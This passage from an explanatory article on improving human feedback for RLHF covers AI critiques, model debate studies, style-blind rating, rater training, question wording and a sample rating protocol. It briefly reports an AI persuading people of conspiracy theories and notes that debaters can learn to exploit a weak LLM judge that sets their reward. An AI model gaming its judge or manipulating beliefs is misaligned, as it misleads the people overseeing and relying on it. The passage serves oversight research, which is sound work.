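Critiques with more claims reported more real bugs but also more nonexistent ones. A rater who doesn't check each complaint might therefore treat a long list as proof of a bad answer, much as students with little at stake judged a proposed exam by the number of arguments for it.

### Debate between models

A rater with only one AI adviser hears no opposing argument. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially strengthen or weaken belief in the theory, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. Participants rated the AI as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy.

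In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this as part of a study with 507 people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar area of science or technology, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Accuracy stayed about the same with a single AI adviser that participants could question (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

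The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% afterward. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Carro and colleagues describe more mixed results in earlier research. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise it did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly.

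Replacing the human judge with an LLM is risky. In the 2026 study, debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy but gave most other LLM judges no comparable benefit. Debaters can also learn to exploit a weak LLM judge if its verdicts determine their reward. These experiments tested debate on individual claims, so they don't show how much it would help someone compare two long answers.

### What happens if raters can't see the style?

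A project could remove some cues before rating begins by having a program turn both answers into plain paragraphs and delete repetition. Style control instead adjusts for these cues after people have voted.

Layout is easier to equalize than length. In the earlier example about ibuprofen and lisinopril, cutting the longer answer to 50 words could remove its warning about kidney damage, and padding the shorter answer would waste the rater's time. It seems safer to delete only repetition and pleasantries and leave any remaining difference. If a language model does the rewriting, it might also correct or introduce mistakes, so someone would have to compare its version with the original.

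Hiding style from raters also removes formatting that users care about. Numbered steps help people follow a recipe, and a table may be the clearest way to compare six phones. Raters could judge content in the plain versions first, then see the originals and rate their presentation separately.

The developer would still have to choose which versions of the answers to train the reward model on. A reward model trained only on plain text would learn nothing about formatting, so its scores for formatted answers might be unpredictable. Attaching the content ratings to the original answers avoids this problem, but the reward model could still learn to favor lists if accurate answers happen to contain more of them.

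### Training raters and rewording the question

Training and the wording of a question can change the standard people apply when they choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using routes on a grid instead of text. Participants compared short stretches of a vehicle's route. Each move subtracted 1 point, each coin added 1, and reaching the destination added 50.

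People can compare such routes by partial return, which counts only the points earned on the stretch shown, or by regret, which adds up how far each move falls short of the best available one. A vehicle that collects coins while heading away from its destination can do better on partial return but worse on regret than one heading toward it.

The researchers trained ten people in each standard, and both groups' choices fit their standard significantly better than an untrained group's did. When other participants trained on one game and then judged routes in a different one, only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game left people too tired.

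Changing the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices toward the partial return standard. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly move choices toward the regret standard. In a game with random events, a question meant to promote a third standard significantly moved choices toward regret instead. Projects should therefore test new wording on raters before relying on it.

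A similar question for text might be "Which answer makes fewer false claims?" These results give some reason to try it, but a participant who knew the grid's rules could work out the right choice, whereas a rater who understands the question about false claims might still not know which claims are false.

### A sample protocol

The table lists these remedies in the order a project might use them. "Tested on raters" means the step was tested on people judging AI output. "Untested" means none of the studies discussed above measured the step's effect on people's judgments.

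| Step | Status | Basis or main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Let an AI fact-checker settle the claims it is confident about, and give people the rest | Tested on raters | Combined verdicts on sentences were more accurate than the AI's alone |
| 2. Train raters in the criteria, using short practice tasks with feedback | Tested only in other settings | Training changed how people compared routes on a grid |
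| 3. Show both answers as plain text without padding | Untested | Rewriting could change the content |
| 4. Ask whether each remaining claim is true, false or impossible to tell, before asking for a preference | Tested only in other settings | Judging truth first reduced the effect of repetition on belief |
| 5. Provide search results and source passages without an AI verdict | Tested on raters | Evidence improved fact-checking, but the benefit faded with practice |
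| 6. Show AI critiques that quote the text they criticize, and have raters accept or reject each point | Tested on raters | Critiques helped people find flaws, with less clear benefits for comparisons |
| 7. If raters still disagree about a claim, show a short debate and weight their votes by confidence | Tested only in other settings | People judged individual claims, not whole answers |
| 8. Collect separate ratings for accuracy and completeness, then show the original layout and rate presentation | Untested | Earlier impressions could still influence later ratings |
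| 9. If the advice has a quick, checkable outcome, ask for another rating afterward | Tested on raters | Outcomes changed people's ratings of a shopping chatbot |

Raters should give their own verdicts before they see any critiques. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to decide before seeing it. The fact-checker in the first step also needs a safeguard, because nobody would notice when it was confidently wrong. A project could have people check a random sample of the claims the fact-checker had settled.

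Few projects could afford to use every step for every pair. Source passages are a sensible first step for factual answers, and hindsight ratings suit advice whose outcome is known quickly. To test whether another step is worth paying for, a project could omit it for randomly chosen raters and see whether they miss more planted errors.
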